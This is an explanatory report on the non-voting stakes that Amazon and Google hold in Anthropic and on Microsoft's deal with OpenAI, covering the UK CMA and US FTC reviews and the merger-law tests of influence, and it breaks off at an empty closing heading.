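# Big tech's non-voting stakes in frontier AI labs

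## How the stakes were built, 2019 to 2024

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own customers and sell AI models that compete with Claude. Microsoft has had a comparable partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019.

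Frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the most capable AI models, need a great deal of money to train each new model. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion, and expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of the Microsoft, Amazon and Google deals by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, cites his estimate.

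The lab needed scarce chips as well as cash. In 2023 some AI developers reportedly waited months for suitable servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips but don't sell them, so a lab can only rent time on them in those companies' data centres. These cloud providers, called "hyperscalers" because they rent out computing at very large scale, therefore have both the cash and the chips a lab needs. In return they get a big customer, a leading model to resell and a share in the lab's rise in value. Anthropic's founders, however, did not want to hand over control of the company.

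### The instruments

An ordinary share gives its holder an economic claim on a portion of whatever the company turns out to be worth, a vote on who sits on the board and on certain large decisions, and, at a minimum, the information the company must give its stockholders. A company and its investors can agree to split up these rights. Amazon and Google bought the economic claim without the vote, and obtained access to Anthropic's management through separate contracts.

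The fullest public descriptions of how they did it are the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). These are decisions by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, which blacked out many of the figures and some of the terms at the companies' request. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

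The simplest of the instruments is the non-voting share. Its holder gains or loses with the company's value, as other stockholders do, but cannot vote on directors or company decisions. Google bought non-voting shares from Anthropic in a series of purchases.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on terms set in advance. Until it converts, the investor is a lender with a right to repayment and no ownership of the company. If the agreed conditions are met, the investor receives shares in place of the debt. At many companies, the investor also gains a vote at that point, but Anthropic's notes convert only into non-voting stock, so Amazon and Google have no vote before or after conversion.

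During 2025 Amazon converted portions of its Anthropic notes into non-voting preferred stock (preferred stock usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares when a company pays out). Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* reports a $5.6 billion gain for that year, primarily from the conversion, and a further $7.7 billion gain from rises in the prices of its private holdings, also mostly because of Anthropic. An investor without a vote can evidently still make large gains, and has good reason to care what the lab does next.

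The last part of these deals is the side letter, a contract between a company and a single investor that supplements the main investment documents. Google's side letter lets it consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. Amazon has the same right and may also raise its concerns about such issues with Anthropic. The CMA removed the list of issues and some further rights from both decisions, so the public record of these rights is incomplete. Anthropic's managers don't have to follow the advice they receive. Still, the right to raise concerns with management gives Google and Amazon more access than a passive fund that reads the annual accounts, and their cloud contracts give them further information about Anthropic's business.

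Lichtenberg compares the Anthropic stakes to Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which was then in serious trouble. Under the companies' *Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (1997), Microsoft paid $150 million for 150,000 shares of non-voting convertible preferred stock. These were convertible into about 9.1 million common shares at an initial price of $16.50 each. MacDailyNews' *What ever became of Microsoft’s $150 million investment in Apple* (2014) gives a conversion price of $8.25 and about 18.1 million common shares, and reports that Microsoft had converted all its preferred stock by 2001. The figures differ because Apple split its stock two for one in 2000, which halved the conversion price and doubled the number of common shares.

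Microsoft's investment in Apple, like the recent investments in AI labs, came with commercial agreements. Microsoft promised new versions of Office for the Mac, Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser, and the two companies cross-licensed their patents, according to MacTech's *Microsoft and Apple Affirm Commitment to Build Next Generation Software*. The deal is a weaker precedent on voting rights, because Microsoft's preferred stock converted into Apple's voting common stock, while Anthropic's investors have no such route to a vote. Microsoft did, however, sign covenants on voting and on buying more shares.

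### The deals

Google came first, signing the earliest version of its side letter with Anthropic in October 2022. The two companies revised it as late as August 2024. Google's publicly reported investments date from 2023, when it invested $550 million early in the year and agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. FTC staff list the total as $2.55 billion. Because that figure comes from press reports and includes the full "up to" $2 billion, it is better read as the most Google had promised by then than as the amount it had paid. The date of the side letter suggests that the relationship is somewhat older than the reported investments.

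The CMA also withheld the size of Google's holding. In May 2024, a person familiar with the matter told Billy Perrigo of TIME that Google and Amazon each owned less than 15% of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), court documents later put Google's stake at roughly 14%, with a contractual cap of 15%.

Google signed two commercial agreements alongside the investment. One covers computing, including Google's own AI chips (TPUs) and chips from other makers such as Nvidia. The other, set out in a "Strategic Alliance Agreement" in March 2024, lets Google offer Claude on Vertex AI, its cloud service for using AI models.

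Amazon followed in September 2023 with a promise to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It invested $1.25 billion that month and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024, through two convertible notes. In November 2024 it announced another $4 billion, which brought its total to $8 billion. GeekWire reported at the time that Amazon would remain a minority investor and that the new money gave it no seat on Anthropic's board or on the trust that elects part of that board.

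The commercial side of Amazon's deal was broader than Google's. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider and planned to run most of its workloads there, according to the companies' 2023 announcement on Business Wire. It agreed to build and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia, Amazon's in-house AI chips, and to help develop later versions of them. It also committed long-term to offering new Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent of Vertex AI. Amazon got a licence to use Anthropic's models in its own products.

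All of these agreements are non-exclusive. Anthropic could rent computing from Google while AWS was its primary provider, and could sell Claude through both clouds as well as directly. OpenAI accepted tighter terms in 2019, when it made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. By late 2024 Microsoft had put a reported $13.75 billion into OpenAI, and according to TIME, their agreement entitled Microsoft to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. Amodei told Perrigo that Anthropic's deals were "just worlds apart" from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

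He has a point about exclusivity. But a lab that runs most of its work on one company's machines may find it slow and expensive to leave, even if its contract allows it to. Anthropic also committed to spending set sums on its investors' cloud computing.

### Who holds the votes

At most American companies, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors choose the chief executive. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that these rules push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, and that this works badly when a company's decisions do great harm to people who have no contract with it. Anthropic expects AI to cause such harm on an unusual scale, from national security risks to economic disruption.

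Anthropic's first response was to incorporate in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, which allows directors to weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' returns. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told TIME this was "a flexibility, not a mandate". Stockholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit, but as far as Israel knew, members of the public could not sue a board that put profit ahead of safety.

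The second response was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a growing part of the board, and eventually a majority, through a special class of shares called Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the Trust, note in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that these shares carry a very small financial claim. The Trust's holding is therefore roughly the opposite of Amazon's and Google's large stakes, which carry no votes.

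The Trust gained the right to elect Anthropic's directors in stages. At first it could elect one of the five, and in May 2024 it chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. According to Israel and to incorporation documents that Perrigo reviewed, the number would rise to two in July 2024 and three that November, because Anthropic had passed certain fundraising milestones. Most of the $7 billion that Anthropic had raised in the preceding year came from Amazon and Google, so their money probably helped speed up the transfer of board control to the trustees.

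Stockholders with voting shares elect the other directors. Anthropic reserved one seat for investors in its 2023 Series C funding round or later rounds, but only those with voting stock can help fill it. Amazon and Google lacked voting stock. Holders of the earlier Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, also have no votes.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, sitting trustees have chosen their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the original five trustees, resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

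All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they wrote an early version of the Trust into their first investment documents in 2021, before either cloud provider had invested. The practical reason, according to Israel, was to keep investors' interests from forcing the release of a model the founders were unsure about. The first company to release the best model gains commercially, but safety researchers want more time to test it. Amodei saw this concern confirmed in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later under pressure from staff, venture capitalists and Microsoft.

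These are reasons for limiting the power of investors in general. In its account of the Trust, Anthropic gives no separate reason for denying votes to Amazon and Google. Critics have suggested that the companies chose the terms to avoid merger control, the rules under which an authority may review one company's purchase of a stake in another. The clearest link between the non-voting shares and the founders' stated aims is a clause in the Trust's rules that lets a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust, or its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" for an experimental design, and the required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power. Amazon and Google might have been able to use the clause if their shares carried votes. Israel told TIME that they cannot, because their shares would not count towards the supermajority.

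Israel's reply answers the worry about the cloud providers better than the worry about the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that stockholders can apparently overrule the Trust, and Anthropic has not published the details. Israel's reply does not resolve that objection for investors who do have votes.

The Trust is also a limited check on the cloud providers' commercial relations with Anthropic. The directors it elects still owe legal duties to Anthropic's stockholders, and Anthropic does not expect the trustees to intervene in its "ordinary commercial strategy", which presumably includes whose chips it rents and the terms for reselling Claude. Managers make those decisions, and Amazon and Google have a right to advise them. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, described a harder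 case to Perrigo, in which Anthropic runs short of money. He expected its board to ask whether its duty to stockholders required it to accept a big technology company's capital and any conditions attached.

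## The UK merger reviews and the test of material influence, 2023 to 2026

Between December 2023 and March 2025, the CMA looked into five partnerships between big technology companies and AI developers to decide whether any was a merger. Under UK law, a partnership can count as a merger even if the investor has no voting rights.

### What counts as a merger

The CMA can review only what the Enterprise Act 2002 calls a "relevant merger situation". One requirement is that two enterprises have "ceased to be distinct", meaning that they have come under common ownership or control. Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence over a company's commercial policy, including its strategic direction and its behaviour in the market. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine the company's policy in practice without a majority of votes. The highest is full legal control through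 a controlling interest. Moving up a level creates a new merger situation, which the CMA can review, but investing more money while staying at the same level does not.

An investor can have material influence over a company through votes, for instance if it has enough to block a special resolution, or through a seat on the board. The CMA also looks at supply contracts, loans that the lender could threaten to withdraw, and whether managers would avoid a plan because they expected it to cause conflict with the investor. *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that an investor can have material influence without owning any shares if a commercial agreement makes one company depend heavily on the other.

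Under the rules that the CMA applied to Anthropic in 2024, a deal also had to meet a size test. Either the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share.

Finally, the CMA normally has four months after a deal has gone through to refer it for an in-depth investigation. This period does not start until the deal is public or the CMA knows about it.

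The CMA considers whether a deal harms competition only if the deal meets all these conditions. None of its four decisions on investments in AI labs reached that stage. The fifth case did, and it mainly concerned Microsoft's hiring of much of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, the CMA found that it had jurisdiction, then cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection's UK presence was so limited.

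### Mistral and dependence on a supplier

The first decision concerned Microsoft's €15 million investment in convertible bonds from Mistral, a French AI developer, part of a €120 million issue. On conversion, Microsoft would have owned less than 1% of the company, with no board seat and no veto. Mistral had also promised to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for some of its computing and to sell its main commercial models there.

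In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA reasoned that a contract to supply computing can give the supplier material influence over an AI developer if it leaves the developer dependent on that supplier. Warning signs include exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that restrict how it may commercialise its own technology. The same reasoning applies to a contract to distribute models through a cloud provider's platform.

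Mistral wasn't dependent in this sense, because it bought most of its computing elsewhere and customers could already get its models through Amazon's Bedrock and other channels. The CMA closed the case on 17 May 2024. The broad principle it had stated didn't affect the outcome, so the decision gives little idea of how much dependence would amount to material influence.

### Two decisions on Anthropic

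Amazon looked like a harder case because it was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and had a right to advise Anthropic's managers. The CMA accepted that such a right, like contracts for computing and distribution, could in principle contribute to material influence. Amazon consistently denied having material influence over Anthropic.

In September 2024 the CMA closed its review of Amazon's deal with Anthropic without deciding whether Amazon had material influence, because the deal met neither size threshold for a merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was below the £70 million threshold. Officials also tried various descriptions of what both companies sold, measured the shares in several ways and asked third parties for data, but found no combined share of supply that reached 25%.

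Less than two months later, in the Google case, Anthropic again fell short on turnover. This time the CMA left the share of supply test undecided and ruled on influence instead, finding that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

Google had no votes and no board seat, and Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, none of its Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees had ever worked at Google. Google did have consultation rights, but the CMA noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, and that their interests might not align with Google's. It therefore thought Google unlikely to gain material influence "through its consultation rights alone". It reasoned similarly about Google's expertise in AI, since Amazon and other shareholders also had considerable expertise.

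On supply, the CMA thought Anthropic had arranged its contracts so as not to depend on any one company. Amazon was its main source of computing, it sold Claude through several channels, and it kept raising money from a range of investors. None of the contracts required Anthropic to get Google's consent for a course of action. Officials also read many of the two companies' internal documents, which showed a lot of contact, mostly technical and about carrying out the cloud and distribution agreements. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests in practice.

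The documents are the strongest part of this evidence because they concern what happened, not just what the contracts allowed. The argument from shared rights is weaker because Amazon and Google, though they compete for Anthropic's business, both sell cloud computing and develop rival models, so they may well give Anthropic the same advice on some questions. The argument from several suppliers doesn't apply to Amazon. Google's influence was limited partly because Amazon supplied so much of Anthropic's computing, which is a reason to worry more about Amazon.

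Such rights can go unnoticed for a long time. The CMA learned of those in Google's side letter only on 18 April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon, about a year and a half after Google signed the first version of the letter.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had far more leverage over OpenAI than Google had over Anthropic, though its formal powers were almost as limited. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists Microsoft's investments as $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024. Microsoft had only the voting rights that usually protect a financial investor. It had no right to appoint a director to the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had included that right, but Microsoft never used it.

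Microsoft's commercial rights included exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider and an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept some rights out of that licence, among them the rights to any "artificial general intelligence". The two companies also shared revenue.

During the inquiry, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even this much influence, but by September 2024 it was telling the CMA about the ways Microsoft could influence five "critical inputs", which the published text does not identify.

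The CMA could not act on Microsoft's admission because the four-month deadline had passed long before. Officials had not pursued the 2019 investment because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. They looked again in February 2023, when Microsoft sent a briefing note about its new agreements, and decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that this had not changed. The CMA could therefore investigate only whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

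#### The return of Sam Altman

The CMA opened its inquiry because of events at OpenAI in November 2023. On the 17th, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. On the evening of the 19th, Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new AI laboratory. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On the morning of the 21st, Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would take any who wanted to come. That evening, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

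Microsoft had apparently helped to reverse the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman within days, although it had no director on the board. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, which got less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. During the crisis Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior staff, and hardly at all with the board. OpenAI's executives and employees organised the petition, and their threat to leave put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft had a say on the new directors through Altman, but the CMA did not consider its role decisive.

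The CMA also accepted that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's active support. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that formal rights show who has power over a company. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff worked because it could employ hundreds of researchers at once and give them the computing power to continue their work. No clause about votes or board seats would have prevented this. But de facto control means being able to determine a company's policy, and one crisis in which the staff wanted the same outcome as Microsoft is weak evidence of that ability.

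Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten by January 2025.

#### Computing as leverage

The decision's account of computing is more relevant to Amazon and Google than Altman's return, which gets most of the attention. OpenAI's need for computing grew rapidly while it had one supplier. The CMA concluded from documents and OpenAI's own submissions that this let Microsoft exert "significant pressure". It redacted most of the examples, but the remaining text shows that Microsoft's conduct affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with certain companies that used other clouds.

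In January 2025, more than a year into the inquiry, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement. Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity became a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy from others what Microsoft didn't supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training, which opened the way to Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX. But Microsoft remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their software. Even then, the CMA thought that supplying computing gave Microsoft a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

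There was also evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI had found new investors in October 2024. It had also launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and agreed a deal with Apple, although Microsoft seems to have been content with the Apple deal. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's policy. Microsoft's influence had therefore not risen to the level of control, so the CMA had nothing to review.

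That conclusion addresses only whether Microsoft *currently* had de facto control. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft, and it made no separate finding about 2023 or 2024, when Microsoft's exclusivity was still intact. A partnership can apparently become less controlling during a review, and the regulator then assesses it in that later form.

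### Too weak or too open

Campaigners thought politics had influenced the result. In January 2025 the government had unexpectedly replaced the CMA's chair and made clear that the regulator should do more to encourage growth and investment, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, had once run Amazon's UK business. Foxglove, a London group that campaigns against tech companies' power, complained that those companies had persuaded the government to weaken the regulator.

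The evidence for political interference in this decision is thin, although the timing looks bad. CMA officials had reached much the same view of Microsoft's influence in February 2023, and both Anthropic decisions came before the change of chair. The campaigners have a stronger case about what the CMA left unexamined. The CMA had worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in cloud services and office software, but it never tested this because it had no jurisdiction. It wrote that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise", so these cases do not prove that the partnerships are harmless.

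Business lawyers make nearly the opposite complaint. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* describes the tests of material influence and share of supply as "notoriously expansive". Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* accuses the CMA of stretching them to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK. Another objection, made in MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, is that the idea of dependence is so broad that the CMA can only ever catch a handful of the cases it covers, and so risks treating companies in the same sector unequally.

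The lawyers are right that the test's outcome is hard to predict. The CMA took 15 months to conclude that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. But a test limited to votes and board seats would not have covered Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which Microsoft conceded it had.

The EU's test is harder to meet than the UK's. It requires "decisive influence", roughly the power to determine or veto a company's strategic decisions, so material influence alone does not meet it. Fortune (2024) reported that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI because the partnership fell short of a takeover.

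### The law in 2026

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the size tests from 1 January 2025. The turnover threshold rose from £70 million to £100 million. The 25% share of supply test remains, but at least one of the companies must now have UK turnover above £10 million. A new test aimed at large buyers applies where one company has at least a 33% share of supply of a good or service in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some link to the UK, such as customers there. The two companies need not sell the same thing.

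The test of material influence may change. In January 2026 the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* set out plans to give businesses more certainty about which mergers the CMA will investigate. The CMA can currently consider any factor it finds relevant, but Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* explains that the government wants exhaustive lists instead. This matters for AI partnerships because the reasoning in the Mistral decision would have no legal basis if the list for material influence omitted commercial dependence.

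The CMA, in *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, supported the vast majority of the wider package. Cleary Gottlieb thought the limits on jurisdiction did not go far enough. McDonald, writing for the consumer group Which? in *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime*, thought several of the proposals lacked evidence. Norton Rose Fulbright doubted the lists would make much difference in practice, given the factors that would stay on them.

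The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's programme for Parliament, included a Competition Reform Bill to carry out the plans. At the end of October, the government's consultation page still listed the feedback as being analysed, and the government had relabelled the proposals as the work of the Starmer government of "2024 to 2026". It had apparently not introduced the bill, so the open-ended material influence test still applies.

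Under today's rules, the size test that ended the Amazon case would probably no longer prevent a review of investments in Anthropic. If the UK accounts for 3% of Anthropic's sales, for example, its UK sales pass the £100 million threshold once its worldwide sales reach about £3.3 billion a year. Worldwide sales were far above that by 2026, although the test lags because it uses the last full financial year. Google's new purchases would probably qualify even if Anthropic were below the threshold, because Google's share of UK web search satisfies the test for large buyers. Amazon may well qualify in the same way through online retail or cloud computing.

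The CMA would still have to find material influence, and do so in time. A new Google deal that created such influence would fairly clearly be open to review, because the CMA found none in 2024. Amazon's position is less clear because the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence in 2024. If it did, a further investment that left its influence at the same level would probably give the CMA nothing new to review, as with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

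## The US study and the rules on shares without votes, 2024 to 2025

The FTC could demand the contracts behind the same partnerships without accusing anyone of breaking the law, whereas the CMA had to show that a merger existed before it could ask about competition.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require a company to answer written questions about its business, management and relations with other companies, even if the agency does not suspect it of wrongdoing. On 25 January 2024 the commissioners voted 3-0 to send such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave them 45 days to respond, according to the FTC's announcement. The orders covered the agreements and side letters, the reasons for each deal, and the investor's influence over matters such as pricing, product launches and hiring. They also covered whatever senior managers had written about the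 effect on competition.

The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the FTC published its staff's report on 17 January 2025. Staff blacked out passages and left out names to protect trade secrets, so many findings concern "at least one" partnership. This makes the report harder to apply to Anthropic, because an alarming-sounding term may belong only to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

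### What the contracts contained

The investors had financial rights beyond equity. Press reports described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, and internal documents confirmed some form of it in more than one. Some of the companies had considered a future outright purchase of the lab by the cloud provider, though others were less receptive to the idea.

FTC staff found that, besides consultation rights, at least one partnership gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought such rights might let an investor influence a lab, but found that the investors had used them to varying degrees.

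The parity terms were more restrictive. At least one lab effectively had to keep the models on its investor's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first or offer a substantially better version there. One cloud provider had also sought parity on features, prices, marketing and sales commissions. A lab under such terms can launch a model without anyone's consent, but it has less freedom in how it competes with its investor for customers.

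### Money that comes back

The labs also promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which staff called "circular spending". According to press reports staff collected, Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to AWS over five years, as much as Amazon had promised to invest in 2023. Its reported commitment to Google was at least $3 billion, more than the $2.55 billion Google had promised to invest by then.

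In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a lab, which agrees to spend $800 million of it on the provider's computing over four years. Supplying that computing costs the provider $500 million, so it makes $300 million on the sales and its net outlay for the stake is $700 million. If the lab collapses after spending the money, the provider loses $700 million, whereas a pension fund that bought the same stake would lose $1 billion.

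The sales in this example are real, since the lab uses the computing. But the provider has financed its customer, so the sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a company that pays from its own revenue. The saving also depends on whether the lab would have rented the same machines without the investment. If so, the provider would have made the $300 million anyway.

The internal documents suggest that the investments and cloud commitments were linked, although at least one of the companies said publicly that they were separate and that different teams had negotiated them. One cloud provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it risked little on the data centres, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the lab defaulted.

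### Three areas to watch

Staff did not assess whether any of this harmed competition. They named three areas to watch, starting with access to computing and skilled engineers. A cloud provider that owns part of one lab may have a reason to favour that lab over others when chips are scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. Another document attributed "hoarding behavior" to steep discounts for a few large customers. Neither document shows that a provider held back chips to hurt its partner's rivals, and a shortage combined with a few huge customers could have caused the same problems.

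The next concern was the difficulty of switching to another cloud. A lab that has contracted to spend billions with one provider has less to spend elsewhere. Software written for Amazon's Trainium chips also does not run on Nvidia's, so a lab that leaves Amazon may have to rewrite the code that works directly with the chips. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

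The evidence on sensitive information is the most concrete, because staff had documents showing what the investors received as well as contracts setting out their entitlements. At least one cloud provider saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, employees could spend most of their time inside the other company, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

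The labs gained from this closeness too, through engineering help and computing at discounts much larger than some of the advertised ones. Removing the equity would solve only part of the information problem, because any cloud provider that hosts other developers' models can see how much its customers use each one, even if it owns no shares in those developers. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in 2024, most of them presumably from companies in which it had no stake.

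### The argument over the report

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but they disagreed about what it had established. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the press release that it showed how such partnerships can tie a lab to one provider, keep start-ups from getting what they need to build AI, and expose confidential information. FTC staff had written more cautiously that the partnerships could or might have these effects. They said their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, which would need evidence from companies outside the study, and they warned against applying their findings to every partnership between a cloud provider and an AI developer.

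Ferguson (2025) took up those caveats in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He welcomed the account of the contracts but objected to the section on areas to watch. He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and that readers should skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He was still concerned about the stakes themselves, and wanted the FTC to make sure that big technology companies did not control AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.

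Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection and suggested future study of whether contracts between these companies might include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

Outside the agency, Steidler concluded in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* that Khan had spent a year looking for harm to competition and "found nothing". The study did not demonstrate the harm she described, but it wasn't designed to find a violation, and it did find parity terms, circular spending and flows of confidential data. Ferguson's position is more persuasive than either Khan's or Steidler's, though he gives too little weight to the material on information, much of which concerns events that had already happened.

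*FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, takes the FTC's report more seriously, treating it and the two statements together as a guide to what the incoming Republican majority would do.

So far that majority, with Ferguson as chair, has not publicly challenged any of the three partnerships. The closest it has come is continuing a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that began under Khan. Holmes reports in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that officials asked rivals about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Ferguson took over the investigation in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) describes new demands to at least half a dozen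 companies, with many questions about how Microsoft licenses its software.

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, but over possible risks to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The subpoenas that Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reported in October are part of this inquiry and have no evident connection to who owns the labs.

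### Why votes matter in US law

Two relevant parts of US merger law treat votes very differently. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of certain large deals and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. During that time the agencies can demand more documents or prepare to sue.

For shares, the duty to notify depends on whether they are "voting securities", meaning securities that let the holder vote for directors now or after conversion. The agency's introductory guide, FTC (2024), gives a threshold of $200 million, which the FTC adjusts each year. Above it, a deal can be notifiable however small the companies are. Amazon's first note, at $1.25 billion, was far above the adjusted threshold, so its size did not exempt it from notification.

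Convertible notes that can turn into voting shares have a separate exemption. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* (1978), an investor can buy them without notifying anyone, whatever their value, but may have to notify before converting them. vLex's *Not Just Mergers FTC Highlights Commonly Missed HSR Reportable Transactions* discusses an FTC reminder that companies often overlook such filings. Amazon did not face this later filing because its notes could turn only into non-voting stock. On the published terms, neither the purchase nor the 2025 conversion involved voting securities.

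In an informal reply to a lawyer, Verne (2001), of the FTC's staff, agreed that nominally non-voting shares counted as voting securities where the holder also had a contractual right to name most of the board. No public information suggests that Amazon or Google has such a right. Consultation rights and cloud contracts are much weaker than that.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition, and its text does not require the stock to carry votes. The notification law did not change that standard, as FTC (1983) noted, so a deal that nobody had to report can still be illegal. The US government can sue over such a deal years later, while the CMA normally has four months to act.

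In the best-known precedent, the chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and also sold it paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court found that the stake broke Section 7 because it had helped du Pont win General Motors' business. A lower court then proposed to let du Pont keep the shares but pass most of the votes to its own stockholders. In 1961 the Supreme Court rejected this plan and ordered du Pont to sell the shares.

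Amazon and Google likewise sell to a company they partly own. But the comparison is limited because du Pont's shares carried votes when it won the business, and the 1961 ruling addressed how to remedy a violation the Court had already found. It does not establish that a stake without votes is illegal from the start.

Section 7 also exempts stock that a company buys "solely for investment" and does not use, "by voting or otherwise", to reduce competition. An investor that advises management, sees confidential figures and sells a rival product would have some difficulty showing that it is purely passive. The government would still have to prove likely harm to competition.

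The merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2023 describe three ways in which a minority stake can harm competition. The investor may influence the other company, learn its secrets, or compete less hard because it shares in the other company's profits. The third can happen without voting rights or any contact between the companies. The FTC's study produced much evidence about access to information, but it did not measure whether any of the investors had competed less.

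### Did the investors avoid votes to avoid review?

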